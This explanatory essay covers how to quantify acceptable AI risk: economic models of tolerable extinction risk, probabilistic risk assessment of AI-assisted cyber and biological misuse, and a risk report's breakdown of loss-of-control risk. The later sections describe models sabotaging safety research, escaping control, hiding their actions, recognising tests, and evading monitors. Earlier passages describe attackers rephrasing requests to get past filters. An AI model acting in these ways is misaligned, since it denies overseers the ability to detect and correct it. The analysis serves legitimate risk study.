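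e^(−δT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. The size of the population and the rate at which society discounts the future cancel out, because they affect the gains and the losses equally. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If the risk is 1% a year, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should stop immediately. Jones says that he made up both of these risk figures, and that the true uncertainty surely covers both.

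As people become richer, each year of life becomes more valuable. With a 1% annual risk, society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a 33% total risk of extinction. At γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. At γ = 3, it should stop when the total risk reaches about 2%.

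The acceptable risk falls so sharply because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's numbers for γ = 2, a person today has 6 units of wellbeing out of a possible 7. Unlimited wealth could add only one more unit, while death would take away all six, so nobody should accept more than a 1 in 7 chance of death for it.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at the moment it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" is the extreme case of a singularity, in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. "Longer lives" means that AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

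| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1%, half of the 1 in 7 above, because ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain. Longer lives make a far greater difference because extra wealth is worth less and less to people who are already rich, while the model puts no such limit on the value of extra years of life. Discounting and mortality together reduce the value of future years by 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it, which makes a steady stream of future wellbeing worth a third more. That justifies a risk of up to 25%, even without any extra consumption.

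Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is partly because the birth rate stays the same, so the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example without this effect or any discounting, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

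Jones uses these percentages to show which assumptions matter, not to recommend a level of risk. He points out that his models leave out safety research and the option of waiting until AI is safer. The models also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The same feeling supports a steeper F-N line.

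### Bostrom's case for accepting high risks

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts even more weight on longer lives. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without superintelligence.

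In his simplest model, society either launches superintelligence now or never does. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical breakthrough. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a maximum of 33%. Diminishing returns matter less. People may value their thousandth year less than their next one, but with the rate of decline that Bostrom takes from health economics, the 97% falls only to about 93%.

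Comparing only a launch now with no launch at all makes high risks look more attractive than they are, because society can also wait. Bostrom's later models include this option and assume that 2.5% of people die each year until the launch. If the risk today is 10%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.7%. Otherwise, more people would die during the wait than the extra safety would save on average. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is between a few months and several years. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he often favours a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing briefly before release.

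The 2.5% rate overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom also reports that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year. His model's rate is three times higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. At 0.8%, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it reduced a 10% risk to below about 9.3%. Even if only existing people count, as Bostrom assumes, the case for waiting is stronger than in his model.

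### Future people and unequal gains

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on leaving out future generations. Suppose that 62 million people die during a year's delay who would have lived without it. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than are lost. If another 800 billion future people also count, a reduction of 0.008 points is enough. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best when future generations are included.

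In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic objected that society should not base its decisions on the interests of existing people alone. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they give little weight to people in other countries, let alone to people thousands of years from now. Even if that is true, it does not show that governments are right. Bostrom acknowledges in a preface to the online version that finding the best overall date for superintelligence would require considering other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

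Averages also hide large differences between people who are alive now. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year has good reason to want an early launch, while someone with a 0.1% chance loses almost nothing by waiting. In Jones's model, poorer people would accept more risk than richer people because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off, who tend to be poor, old or ill, therefore favours an earlier launch. This is a fair reply to the assumption that caution always protects the vulnerable. But Bostrom accepts that it doesn't show poor or sick people would choose an early launch, since they may also care about their grandchildren or have different beliefs about the danger.

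The people who decide how much risk to accept may also gain more than everyone else. Bostrom notes that participants in a successful launch could receive a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors would accept more. A company that weighs its own benefits against everyone's risk will therefore set its limit too high. HSE guards against this with an upper limit on each person's risk, whatever the benefits to others. That limit doesn't settle whether anyone may impose the remaining risk without consent.

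### What a strict limit would cost

A strict limit can lead to more deaths if it delays a life-saving technology. HSE gives the example of electricity, which kills a few people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, each year of delay might result in tens of millions of deaths. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could make AI more dangerous, for example by driving development into secret or military programmes, or by letting computing power build up until progress resumes all at once.

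These costs depend on what happens during the delay. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* replies that humanity faces no threat so urgent that superintelligence is its only hope. Medicine would also continue to improve. Bostrom says that an effective treatment for ageing could come from less advanced AI or ordinary research, and that such a treatment would make a much longer wait worthwhile.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, thinks the benefits of having AI sooner do not justify even a 1% chance of catastrophe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in February 2025, she said she expected most of the world to reject a "whole-number percent risk" of destroying civilisation for the sake of earlier benefits, even if only people alive today mattered. In a later statement, which Häggström quotes in *The situation we are in*, she adds that going more slowly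 could reduce the risk.

Barnes predicts what people would accept but cites no survey as support. Her position is closer to Jones's model than it first appears, because Jones compares having AI now with never having it, while Barnes is talking about having it sooner. If society could get the same AI with no risk of extinction by waiting, the highest risk worth taking to avoid the wait would be much lower than in Jones's comparison, under his assumptions for infinite consumption and γ = 2.

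| Alternative to launching now | Same lifespans | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI after 1 year | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| The same AI after 5 years | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| The same AI after 10 years | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| No AI, ever | 7.1% | 30.4% |

If waiting one year would make AI safe, society should refuse a 1% risk even in return for infinite wealth and doubled lifespans. If it would take five years, a 1% risk would be acceptable in both columns, so Barnes's rule would need a further argument, such as the interests of future generations or the view that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. If waiting would remove only part of the risk, society should, as an approximation, compare that part with these figures.

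*'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include the option of pausing. A programming error affected the original results for the best length of pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

A developer can use both industrial limits and a comparison with benefits, as HSE's framework does. The framework first rules out risks above a fixed limit, then weighs costs and benefits below it. The invented developer could keep 1 in 5,000 a year as the limit for events that kill more than 50 people, add lower limits for larger events, and reduce its risk further wherever the cost is reasonable. Large expected benefits would not entitle it to exceed the limits. If it wanted an exception for superintelligence, it would have to compare a launch now with a later and safer one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*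 argues that regulators are the most legitimate people to set such limits, since this requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits for society as a whole.

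## Estimating the risk of misuse

To check a model against its limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, the hypothetical developer has to estimate how likely people are to use the model in an attack that kills more than 50 people. No useful record of such attacks exists, but the developer can describe how an attack would unfold, estimate the chance of success at each stage, and multiply the estimates together. Engineers call this approach probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise to the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how often a chain of failures would damage a reactor core.

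### From a scenario to a number

A misuse scenario starts with an actor, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks alone, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* identifies 560 possible combinations. SaferAI, the research group behind the paper, cut these to nine by dropping implausible combinations and near-duplicates, and by favouring attacks that are already common.

The choice of scenarios matters because any scenario left out of the model counts as zero risk. SaferAI acknowledges that its selection leans towards familiar attacks, so it could miss one that only AI makes possible. Most organisations do not even systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

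The next step is to break the attack into stages. Suppose the hypothetical developer fears a cyberattack on a system that many people's lives depend on, and expects five serious attempts a year. The attackers have to get into the network, spread through it, take control of critical equipment, and keep control long enough to kill more than 50 people. The developer estimates the chance of success at each stage, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with full use of its model.

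| Stage | Chance without AI | Attempts a year that succeed so far | Chance with AI | Attempts a year that succeed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Spreading | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Taking control | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Causing the deaths | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.2 | 0.0225 |

The table follows one path through an event tree, a diagram that starts with an event and splits at each stage into success and failure. The attack works only if every stage succeeds, so the yearly number of successful attacks without AI is

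5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006

or about one every 167 years. With AI it is 0.0225, or about one every 44 years. AI therefore adds 0.0165 attacks a year. For numbers this small, the expected number of attacks is practically the same as the chance of having one.

Some stages offer several routes. If attackers can try two independent ways of getting in, with chances of success a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Routes with chances of 0.2 and 0.125 would together give the 0.3 in the table. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance of success for the stage is that of the chosen route.

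The developer then applies its safeguards. If they stop 90% of the attacks that AI adds, 0.00165 a year remain, about eight times the limit of 0.0002. To meet the limit, they would have to stop

1 − 0.0002 / 0.0165 ≈ 98.8%

This calculation counts only the additional attacks. If the developer instead counts every attack the model contributes to, and every attacker uses the model, the starting figure is 0.0225 and the safeguards have to prevent about 99.1% of attackers from getting the model's help.

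AI may also encourage more people to attempt an attack. If the number of attempts doubles to ten a year, AI adds 0.039 attacks a year instead of 0.0165, and the safeguards have to stop 99.5% of them. A developer that tests only how much its model helps a given attacker would miss this effect. All these figures assume that the cyberattack is the only scenario. If the same limit also has to cover biological attacks, the safeguards against cyberattacks have to be even better.

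### Carrying the uncertainty through

Nobody knows these chances precisely, so a careful analyst gives each one a range. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, and multiplies them. It repeats this thousands of times to show what the ranges imply for the result.

Suppose the developer is 90% sure that each of the five inputs for the case with AI (the number of attempts and the four chances) is within a factor of two of its best guess. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and 90% of the simulated results lie between about 0.005 and 0.11 attacks a year. The average is about 0.034, roughly 50% higher than the 0.0225 in the table, because doubling an input raises the result by more than halving it lowers the result. Multiplying best guesses can therefore understate the expected number of attacks.

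If all the errors go in the same direction, they don't cancel out, and the range runs from 0.0007 to 0.72 attacks a year. This is a realistic worry because someone who underestimates a model's hacking ability will probably do so at every stage. SaferAI partly allows for this by taking all the values in each simulation round from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together. But its method doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably attempt easier attacks.

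Differences between attackers can also distort the result. Suppose that half of the attempts in the example without AI come from skilled attackers, whose chances of getting in, spreading and taking control are each one and a half times those in the table. The other half come from unskilled attackers, whose chances are half those in the table. The average chance at each stage is unchanged, but the number of successful attacks rises from 0.006 to 0.0105 a year, because those who get in are mostly skilled and so are more likely to succeed at the next stage.

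A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, together with the probabilities for each dependency. An analyst can use one to model the attacker's skill as a common cause of success at several stages of an attack. SaferAI uses a simpler method within its networks, asking experts how likely attackers are to succeed at a stage if they have already succeeded at the one before.

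Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier for experts to judge and shows where a defence would do the most good. But experts asked about small steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore stops dividing a stage when further division would add more error than it removes.

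### Matching safeguards to capabilities

An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and cables. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI system has no comparable parts and may fail in ways its designers never considered. They therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card for the whole system.

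Their suggested formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reproduces, has three terms:

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm, if someone misuses it)

Broad bands reflect how little anyone knows, and they can separate a serious danger from a remote one. They are less useful when an estimate is close to a limit. If each of the three terms could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a 1,000-fold range. A developer could then show that it meets a limit of 1 in 5,000 only if its estimate were far below that limit.

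Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, turn a risk limit into two things that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work, such as how often they contain the model. For a given risk limit, each level of capability requires a minimum level of control. In the cyberattack example, the requirement looks like this:

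| Attacks a year that the model would add without safeguards | Share that the safeguards have to stop |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 80% |
| 0.002 | 90% |
| 0.0165 | 98.8% |
| 0.039 | 99.5% |

A developer can also start from its safeguards and use the table to find how much risk its model may add. If the safeguards stop 90% of the added attacks and the developer can't improve them, the model may add at most 0.002 attacks a year before safeguards, which would raise the total from 0.006 to 0.008, an increase of a third. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because they have few effective safeguards against the worst risks and can mainly vary the capability of their models. Under the framework, a developer that can't reach the required level of control must put development on hold.

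This is clearly better than a capability threshold alone because it sets out how strong the safeguards have to be and why. But it works only if the developer can convert a test score into a number of attacks.

### From benchmark scores to risk

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) observes that no cybersecurity benchmark links a score to a concrete threat, such as a model helping a professional hacker break into critical national infrastructure. To make that link, SaferAI uses expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are lacking. US nuclear regulators also use expert elicitation for power plants.

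*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to SaferAI's nine scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success, and the damage in dollars from a successful attack. The baseline without AI comes from incident data, case studies and expert review.

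To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely an attacker with full access to a model would be to succeed at a given stage of the attack if a particular task were the hardest the model could do. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them.

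Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts, and had one human expert check its answers for implausible values.

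The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. A model that could do every task in both benchmarks would raise it much further. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI seemed to help attackers launch more attacks and succeed more often, so a developer should not look only at the chance of success.

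The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall may be an artefact of Claude's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This lowers the average even if the best guess hardly changes.

Risk estimates can depend heavily on who makes them. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. For the invented developer, a tenfold difference could mean that its safeguards have to stop 99% of the added attacks rather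 than 90%.

That doesn't make the human estimates correct. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. There is some evidence that experts can catch mistakes in the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a test in which researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But this was one person checking figures about ordinary attacks, which is easier than judging what AI will change.

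Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They recommend using the models for comparisons, such as deciding which stage of an attack to defend first, and argue that published numbers let experts see where they disagree. This is a reasonable case for making estimates before they are reliable. If two experts both say that AI gives attackers "significant" help, they may not discover that one means 10% more attacks and the other means ten times as many.

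The models also leave out information that a developer would need to check whether it is within its risk limit. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI without safeguards, so they estimate something close to inherent risk rather than residual risk. They also exclude improvements in victims' defences. Their output is an average yearly loss, which, like any measure of expected harm, doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm, and that rare disasters need separate models.

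Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, the researchers put the best model performance on Cybench at 55% of the tasks. By July 2026, the figure was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* rejected the benchmark as too easy. Once models can do almost every task, a much more dangerous model gets nearly the same score.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* relies mainly on a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, up from three of ten in an earlier evaluation. No earlier model in the comparison had completed it. The test is closer to a real attack than separate exercises are, but with only ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The result also depends on how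 much computation the testers allow. Raising the allowance tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

The paper then adjusts the risk for how a developer releases its model. It sets the exposure from public access at 1, gives restricted access a lower value, and allows a value above 1 for open weights. Under its central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added damage from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year. This implies public access would add about $67 billion in damage a year.

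These figures rest mostly on the researchers' judgement. The starting point is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the permitted exposure would be about 7.5% instead of 1.5%. Losses from public access would exceed $1 billion a year in either case, if the other assumptions are right. But the $1 billion threshold comes from US state laws, which apply it to a single incident, while the model adds up all losses in a year.

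### Measuring how much AI helps novices

A trial can measure uplift more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to the two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

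The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI hurt performance, but the trial also can't rule out that AI helped substantially. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

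Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

That range is too wide for a developer deciding how strong to make its safeguards. Suppose a biological scenario has the same baseline as the cyberattack, 0.006 successful attacks a year, and AI affects only the chance of success. At an uplift of 1.42, the more exact central estimate, the safeguards must stop about 92% of the added attacks. At 2.62, they must stop about 98%. At 0.74, AI makes success less likely, so no safeguards are needed.

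Applying the figure for a typical task at every stage would also be a mistake. An uplift of 1.42 at each of three stages would multiply to almost 2.9, but the same statistical analysis estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for the three core tasks as a sequence.

AI models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks when the trial took place, so its results suggest that benchmark scores overstate how much AI helps novices. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks.

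None of this shows that AI gives little help to a determined attacker. The participants had four hours of training in AI use and could work on the tasks only during sessions, while a real attacker could practise for months. An attacker may also have years of laboratory experience, whereas the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

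The tested models are also out of date. The trial started with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and developers have since released several more capable generations. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, so developers will usually have replaced the models by the time the results are out.

Tests on a computer are quicker than laboratory trials and can cover more kinds of knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience, who mostly did one longer coding task each. Such a study can't show whether people can do the work by hand, which is where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

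### When safeguards are weaker than the model assumes

A scenario model usually represents the safeguards as a single percentage. Taking that percentage from a test of the filter assumes that the filter is always on. Anthropic has disclosed that its biological filters were off for 133 million exchanges involving contractors. For those exchanges, the correct value for the filters in a risk model was 0%, however well they performed in tests.

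Estimating the risk this created would require knowing who had access, how carefully Anthropic had checked them, whether other safeguards were still working, and whether anyone had asked for dangerous help. The number of exchanges doesn't measure that risk, because contractors are a smaller group than the public, Anthropic presumably knew more about them, and most of their exchanges probably had nothing to do with biology.

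Gaps in coverage matter most when the safeguards have to be very strong. The share of attackers a filter stops is the share who encounter it multiplied by the share of those it blocks. In the cyberattack example, the developer has to stop 98.8% of the added attacks. Even a perfect filter would fail if more than 1.2% of those attacks came through an unfiltered route. The developer should therefore measure both how well the filter works and how often it is running.

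Attackers can also retry a blocked request. If a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten phrasings has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. To stop 98.8% of such people, the filter would have to block about 99.9% of individual requests. An attacker who needs many answers has a harder task, and the developer may notice the repeated attempts and close the account. The percentage of requests a filter blocks in testing can therefore overstate or understate the share of attackers it stops, depending on how they behave and how quickly the developer responds.

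Restricting access to approved users has similar weaknesses. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, an auditor checking a claim about exposure would need to know how often identity checks approve the wrong person, how often attackers take over legitimate accounts, and whether attackers can buy access through someone else. The auditor would also have to examine how well the model's weights are protected, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters.

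Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculations because people could still get around the protections of even the best models. To account for safeguards, they suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. The cautious choice is to set that probability at 1 until a developer has evidence for a lower value. In the cyberattack example, this leaves the added risk at 0.0165 a year, more than 80 times the limit.

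## Estimating the risk of losing control of AI systems

A developer can estimate the risk of misuse by analysing each stage of an attack. This method is much harder to apply to a misaligned model, which acts on aims its developer did not intend. The developer would have to know how often such a model would try to sabotage its work or escape its control, how often it would succeed, and how often success would end in catastrophe. There were decades of records on cybercrime before language models existed, but the closest thing to a record for loss of control is a handful of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. All of these incidents were far smaller than a catastrophe.

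Developers cannot run enough tests to show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. Suppose a company's staff give a model 10 million tasks a year, any of which could in principle start a catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 1 in 5,000 a year, the risk per task would have to be below 1 in 50 billion. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so the company would need about 150 billion trials without a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, about 1/300 of that number.

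Even 150 billion trials would not be enough if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The trials are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same parameters. A rare situation that makes one copy dangerous will probably make the others dangerous too, and a test that never includes that situation will miss the problem however often the developer repeats it.

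### Arguments in place of frequencies

Developers therefore rely on structured arguments. The best-known form is the safety case, which Feakins and colleagues trace to safety-critical industries. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe while our staff are using it". The developer divides this into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each. A reviewer can then dispute the evidence, or argue that the smaller claims, even if supported, do not establish the main one.

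The strength of the argument depends on how its claims combine. Suppose it has four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true. If the conclusion needs all four, it has only a 66% chance of holding. If any one would be enough, the chance that all four are false is 1 in 10,000. But claims that depend on the same assumption may all fail at once if that assumption is wrong.

Anthropic described the purpose of its first risk report, a pilot from 2025, as setting out the existing level of risk. The report was therefore not quite a safety case, which has to show that a system is safe enough and so requires a standard for "enough". A risk report can simply conclude that the risk is high. Anthropic (2025) found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It was moderately confident that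 the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection, but did not consider these two points sufficient on their own.

### How Anthropic breaks down the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August develops this approach into a much more detailed argument. It covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall. The report deals with three dangers: misalignment, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment is the most formal. It considers a model that has a powerful role inside an organisation and uses it to make a later catastrophe more likely, and it lists eight pathways:

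- A model could do poor safety research, either by holding back effort across many tasks or by undermining particular projects.
- It could help future misaligned models, by leaving hidden weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data.
- It could run outside its developer's control, either on external computers or on the developer's own.
- It could interfere with other organisations, either in research at other AI developers or in decisions by major governments.

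Most of these pathways would lead to catastrophe only indirectly. Corrupted safety research, for example, would cause harm later, when someone relied on it to release a more dangerous model. A developer that waited for visible harm before revising its risk estimate would revise it too late.

Anthropic then divides misalignment that arises by itself into three kinds. Known misalignment is behaviour the company has already seen. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect the model across a wide range of situations without the company having noticed it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular situations. For each kind, the risk is the product of three factors:

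P(the misalignment exists) × harm if nothing stops it × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

The table shows how Anthropic's claims rate these factors. For the two unknown kinds, it considers only severe misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
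| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with chance | Low |

Misalignment is known to exist, so the first factor gives no reassurance. In an assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and that previous versions had, in rare cases, actively tried to hide what they were doing. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. In August, it similarly argued that the models seemed to be trying too hard to finish their tasks rather than pursuing some other aim. The evidence for this claim was incomplete because Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident, which happened during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

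For pervasive misalignment, almost all the reassurance comes from the claim that it does not exist. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does. It gives four reasons for thinking that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely:

1. Earlier models, which it trained in similar ways, did not show it.
2. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic thinks ordinary training is unlikely to go as badly wrong, although the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it less confident.
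3. The training of the current models probably did not produce it.
4. The company's alignment assessment, a set of tests for unintended behaviour, would probably have revealed it.

Anthropic rates the conclusions from the second and third reasons as only "somewhat unlikely", and those from the first and fourth as "unlikely". Four weak reasons can together make a strong case, but only if they are largely independent. If each reason alone would cut the odds of pervasive misalignment to a third of their original level, four independent reasons would cut them to 1/81 of that level, but four versions of the same evidence would still cut them only to a third. The first and fourth reasons overlap considerably because both assume that Anthropic would notice a misaligned model.

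The case against context-dependent misalignment is weaker, because testers have fewer chances to catch a model that rarely misbehaves. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the eight pathways, and that current models are not capable enough. This argument is reasonable for the models of July 2026, but it will weaken as models become more capable, even if their alignment does not get worse.

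Anthropic's argument about safeguards applies mainly to reversible harms that begin inside the company. The company argues that a misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts, that many of them would happen where it monitors its models, and that monitoring would probably catch at least one, allowing staff to prevent the catastrophe. If the company had a 20% chance of detecting each attempt, it would have an 89% chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts. But if a single attempt could cause irreversible harm, the company would have only a 20% chance of detecting it. Anthropic therefore treats irreversible harms separately, though it still considers them likely to be mitigated.

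Anthropic makes two further claims to cover risks outside the eight pathways and three kinds of misalignment. It considers its list of pathways sufficient because it looked for others and found none that changed the result. As in models of misuse, any pathway missing from the list counts as zero risk. Anthropic also considers deliberately engineered misalignment a low risk, because it would be hard to introduce undetected and few people would have a motive. Outsiders can hardly check that argument, since it depends on who has access and what they want.

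### The claim about covert capabilities

Most of this argument depends on the first of Anthropic's eight claims, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the company's methods for evaluating a model's behaviour and limiting the harm it could do. Finding no sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none if models lack this ability, but very weak evidence if they have it.

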